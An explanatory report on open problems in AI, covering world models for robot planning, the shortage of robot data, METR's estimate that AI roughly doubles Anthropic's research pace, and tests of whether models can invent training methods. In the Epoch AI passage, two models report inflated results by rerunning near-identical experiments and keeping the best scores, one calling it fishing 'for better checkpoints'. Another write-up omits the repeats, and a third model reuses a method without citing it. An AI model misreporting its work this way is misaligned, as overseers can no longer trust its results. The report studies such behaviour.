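Villar-Corrales and colleagues compared Meta's world model, which they developed, with several diffusion models at planning walks through simulated houses. For goals two seconds away, the best diffusion models did as well as Meta's. For goals given as pictures and more than nine seconds away, Meta's model succeeded 39.6% of the time and the best diffusion model 26.9%. When the goal was a sound, Meta's model succeeded 19.1% of the time and the best diffusion model 5.0%. A small version of Meta's model took 6.7 seconds on one GPU to plan a two-second walk, while the largest diffusion model took 2,203 seconds, or about 37 minutes.

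This is the best evidence so far that LeCun's approach helps with planning, but it supports the general theory less than it seems to. Diffusion models that used the same abstract summaries did worse, so abstraction alone doesn't explain the result. Meta's model also predicts each step in a single pass and was pretrained on about 100,000 hours of ordinary video. Without that pretraining, the small version succeeded only 27.8% of the time even at two seconds. A drawback of predicting in one pass is that the model can't generate several possible futures. On the cup task, Meta's model scored 51.2%, no better than Gemini.

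### Why robots have little to learn from

Companies use existing text for pretraining, but hardly anyone records the joint angles and forces they use to load a dishwasher. To get such data, developers usually have a person operate a robot by remote control while software logs the camera images and motor commands. Because this happens in real time, recording 100,000 hours, as much as the video used to train Meta's world model, would take 50 robots a working year of 2,000 hours. Recordings from one robot may also be of limited use for another with a different hand.

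Many current robot models begin as a pretrained model that handles images and text. Developers then train it on the recordings. At each moment, the model receives the camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and has to predict what the operator did next. In one common design, the range of each motor command is divided into 256 steps and each step is a token, so the model predicts a movement the same way it predicts a word.

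A robot that learns by imitation gets few examples of recovering from mistakes, because skilled operators rarely make them. More perfect demonstrations don't fix this. If the robot's hand drifts two centimeters to the side, it may be in a position that never appeared in training, and its next movement is likely to be worse. Developers can add recordings of people correcting the robot, or let it practice by trial and error in a simulator, where mistakes do no damage. But simulators only approximate friction, cloth and liquids.

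A world model can learn how scenes change by training on ordinary video, which is plentiful but contains no motor commands. Developers then need action data only to teach the model the effects of its own movements. Meta's model learned these from 9,702 recorded walks, and an earlier model, V-JEPA 2, needed less than 62 hours of robot video. If this approach works for handling objects as well as for walking, the shortage of robot data will matter much less.

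A frontier model can also control the robot directly, by writing code or choosing from a list of movements. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way on 182 handling tasks from existing benchmarks, which mostly run in simulators. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47.8%, Gemini 4 Argon 44.0% and Astra 41.8%. Some agents moved the gripper precisely but failed to grasp the object. Others put an object on the outside of a basin, or stopped before the job was done.

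These results also show that seeing and acting are different problems. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 68.9% on spatial questions, close to Astra's 69.4%, but completed only 9.3% of the handling tasks. Each model had only one attempt per task, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap on handling tasks is large.

Performance in unfamiliar places depends heavily on how far ahead the system has to plan. Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested their model in simulated houses it had not seen in training. It reached more than 90% of goals two seconds away, but only 1.7% of those in other rooms, 5 to 10 meters away. The best system, which had practiced in the simulator by reinforcement learning, reached 25.2%. Astra reached 78% of its targets in a different household simulator, using only what it could see from its own position. The two tests are too different to compare directly, and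 neither test required picking anything up.

Real kitchens are harder still. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, although its horizon for software was already measured in hours. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

### Data or foundations

The evidence on visual and spatial reasoning favors the view that current methods are enough. Khoja and Hiscott graded the problem as routine engineering. Since then, Astra has nearly matched people on the older kinds of test, and generated puzzles have improved a small model's understanding of real rooms. Scores on newer tests show that much work remains, but they are rising quickly.

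Khoja and Hiscott gave intuitive physics the same grade, reasoning that general progress tends to raise every score. That reason looks weaker now, because after a year of very rapid progress a leading model was still guessing on a task with three cups and a ball. Hassabis lists world models among the missing capabilities, which suggests they need at least a standard breakthrough, and the IntPhys-X results fit his view better.

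LeCun thinks AI needs a paradigm shift to handle the physical world. Meta's planning results give him some support, but its model relies on a transformer and a great deal of pretraining, like the systems he criticizes. If predicting summaries is what current systems lack, companies could probably add it to them, and the advance would be closer to a standard breakthrough than a paradigm shift.

Physical skill is the hardest of the three to grade. Robots can already do more when people operate them by remote control than when models control them. It is unclear whether robot models will improve with more data as language models did. Developers could find out by repeatedly doubling the hours of demonstrations and testing each new model in homes where none were recorded. If the success rate there rose steadily, the remaining problem would be the cost of robots and operators. If it rose only in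 homes similar to those in the recordings, LeCun's case for different foundations would be much stronger.

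## Whether AI can solve the remaining problems itself

Khoja and Hiscott graded each open problem by comparing it with past advances, which people made at human speed. If AI makes research several times faster, even a problem that deserves a hard grade could be solved soon. A breakthrough that would take people 20 years would take five if research went four times faster.

The gain depends on how much of the work AI speeds up. Suppose researchers spend 70% of a project's time thinking, writing code and reading results, and 30% waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI makes their own work ten times as fast, a 100-day project takes 37 days (7 of work and 30 of waiting), which is about 2.7 times as fast. Even if their work took no time, the project would still take 30 days, so it could be at most about 3.3 times as fast.

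AI can also shorten the waiting. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Gains in real training runs are probably much smaller, because engineers have already tuned the code used for them.

### What METR found at Anthropic

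The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

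METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

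That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the drop. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

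METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of progress in training methods and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public can therefore examine part of the case for a doubling but can't verify the 80% figure. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's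 researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. In August the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Many outside forecasters had expected far less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same.

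### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra thinks the assessment points to much earlier dates than most forecasters give. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) first estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working.

Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If each accounted for half of past progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods accounted for two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

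Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra computing, two to three times the progress then requires four to nine times the work. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times the work. This means that each researcher gets as much done in a day as they used to in ten, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues, which is different from each becoming a team of ten.

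Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. In April, after Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that employees were very unlikely to be doing all of their work four times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produce eight times as many lines of code, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

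The square-root assumption matters most for what happens next. The table compares it with the earlier example, in which 30% of a project's time goes to waiting for computers.

| Speedup of researchers' own work | Overall speedup if 30% of the time is waiting | Overall speedup under the square-root assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 10 |
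| 1,000 times | 3.3 | 32 |

The two columns are close at tenfold, where Cotra thinks Anthropic is now, so the results so far can't show which is right. They differ by a factor of three at a hundredfold. The square-root assumption implies that faster researchers can always get more out of the same chips, for example by choosing better experiments.

Cotra's main claim is that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This requires better AI to keep speeding up the research that produces better AI. Some round numbers, which are not Cotra's, show how sensitive the extrapolation is. Suppose Anthropic now makes progress at twice its old rate, and its pace doubles again once it has made another two years' worth of progress at the old rate, which takes 12 months.

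- If every later doubling also takes two years' worth, the second takes 6 months and the third takes 3. Progress becomes explosive within two years.
- If each doubling takes twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes 12 months. That is still very fast, but there is no explosion.
- If each takes three times as much, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and the acceleration fades.

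One year of data can't distinguish between these cases. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The extrapolation also assumes that progress on well-specified tasks represents progress in general, although agents do much worse on messy work.

Computing for experiments may already deserve more of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies also use chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them proportionally more chips. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

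(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labor and research compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives AI 44% and research compute 36%. The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get the extra chips without paying much more for each or taking too many from its customers. If it couldn't, AI's share would be larger. If Tadepalli is right, further acceleration will need many more chips as well as better models.

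### Tests of invention

The remaining problems require new ideas as well as faster research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether models can find such ideas. Epoch AI chose a recent training method that people had invented and asked models that had never seen it to come up with something equally good.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that gives a model more information than a pass-or-fail reward does. When a program fails, the computer usually produces an error message. The method shows the model its failed attempt together with this message and checks which tokens become more or less likely. It then trains the model towards these revised probabilities, so the model gets a signal about every token instead of a single reward for the whole attempt.

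Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong baseline, but it slowed training. After Epoch adjusted for this, the figure was 15%, and this smaller gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as a way "to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. Keeping only the best scores can make a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

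The training data of two newer models probably included the human method, so their results can't show whether they would have invented it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, without citing the source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's score, so carrying out a known idea is also still difficult.

One invention is a small sample, and the comparison is harsh on the models because Epoch chose a method that had worked. Nobody counted the human researchers who tried to improve training that year and found nothing. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have reached 15% either. But an AI company needs successful inventions, and neither model came close to producing one.

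*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a less clearly defined task. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that were not yet public, and had the agents write their own papers on them. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The original authors graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

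The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled the authors'. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and took the failures as proof that the ideas were wrong. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half the money for the model unspent.

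The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also had only two papers, although repeating one with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, but the improvement METR found in Claude Mythos 5.2 was specifically on verifiable tasks, and these agents failed on other kinds of work.

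The AI company Prime Intellect saw a similar outcome when it had several models compete to improve an exact score without internet access. The models differed widely in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but none found a fundamentally new method. The best solutions combined components similar to published ones.

### Many experiments or better judgment

These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because AI can double a company's pace while people supply the important ideas. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between paradigm shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That share may include the most important ones. For example, a single decision to train models on problems with checkable answers led to the reasoning models.

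Whether AI can solve the remaining problems depends mainly on whether it can find the missing ideas through many fast, checkable experiments, or whether finding them takes judgment and computing power that AI doesn't supply. If one idea in 1,000 works and a small experiment can reveal it, a company that tests 3,000 ideas has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The company could do this without good judgment about which ideas to try, as long as the experiments were cheap and the results could be scored reliably.

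Limits on computing power may not prevent AI from solving the remaining problems itself. The OpenRSI Index, a planned benchmark for AI research agents, includes a pretraining task that takes 18,432 GPU-hours per run. Running 3,000 tests of that size would take roughly three weeks on 100,000 GPUs, about as many as OpenAI used to train Astra. But if an idea works only in a model as large as Astra, each test would take a full training run, and no company could run thousands of those.

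Judgment is harder to replace. If 5% of useless ideas look good by chance, 3,000 tests would produce about three real successes and 150 false ones. Repeating the promising experiments once would leave about eight false successes if the agents reported the results honestly, which Epoch's two models did not do. Repeating experiments would not help if the score measures the wrong thing.

Some of the open problems suit this kind of search better than others. Data efficiency suits it best, because small models can show whether a method learns more from the same text. Continual learning can also be tested, but each trial has to last long enough to show whether the model keeps its old skills. Robots have to practice in real time unless a simulator is accurate enough. Taste and research judgment suit it worst, because agents would need a trustworthy way to score them, and current methods don't provide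 one.

Several results in the next year could favor one view over the other. If METR or another evaluator repeats the Anthropic assessment and finds the pace well above double, Cotra's compounding will look more likely. If the pace is still double, that would suggest that harder problems or a shortage of chips are cancelling out the gains from better AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does and how they allocate their computing power. Those figures would help test Tadepalli's explanation.

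Epoch plans to repeat its test with more inventions, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and stronger models. High scores on methods a model could not have seen would be strong evidence that AI can supply ideas as well as labor. The clearest sign would be an AI finding a way for models to keep learning for months without losing old skills. Other companies would have to be able to reproduce the method, and the central idea could not have come from people. If AI research keeps speeding up but every such idea still comes from people, the number of good ideas people have will increasingly limit progress.
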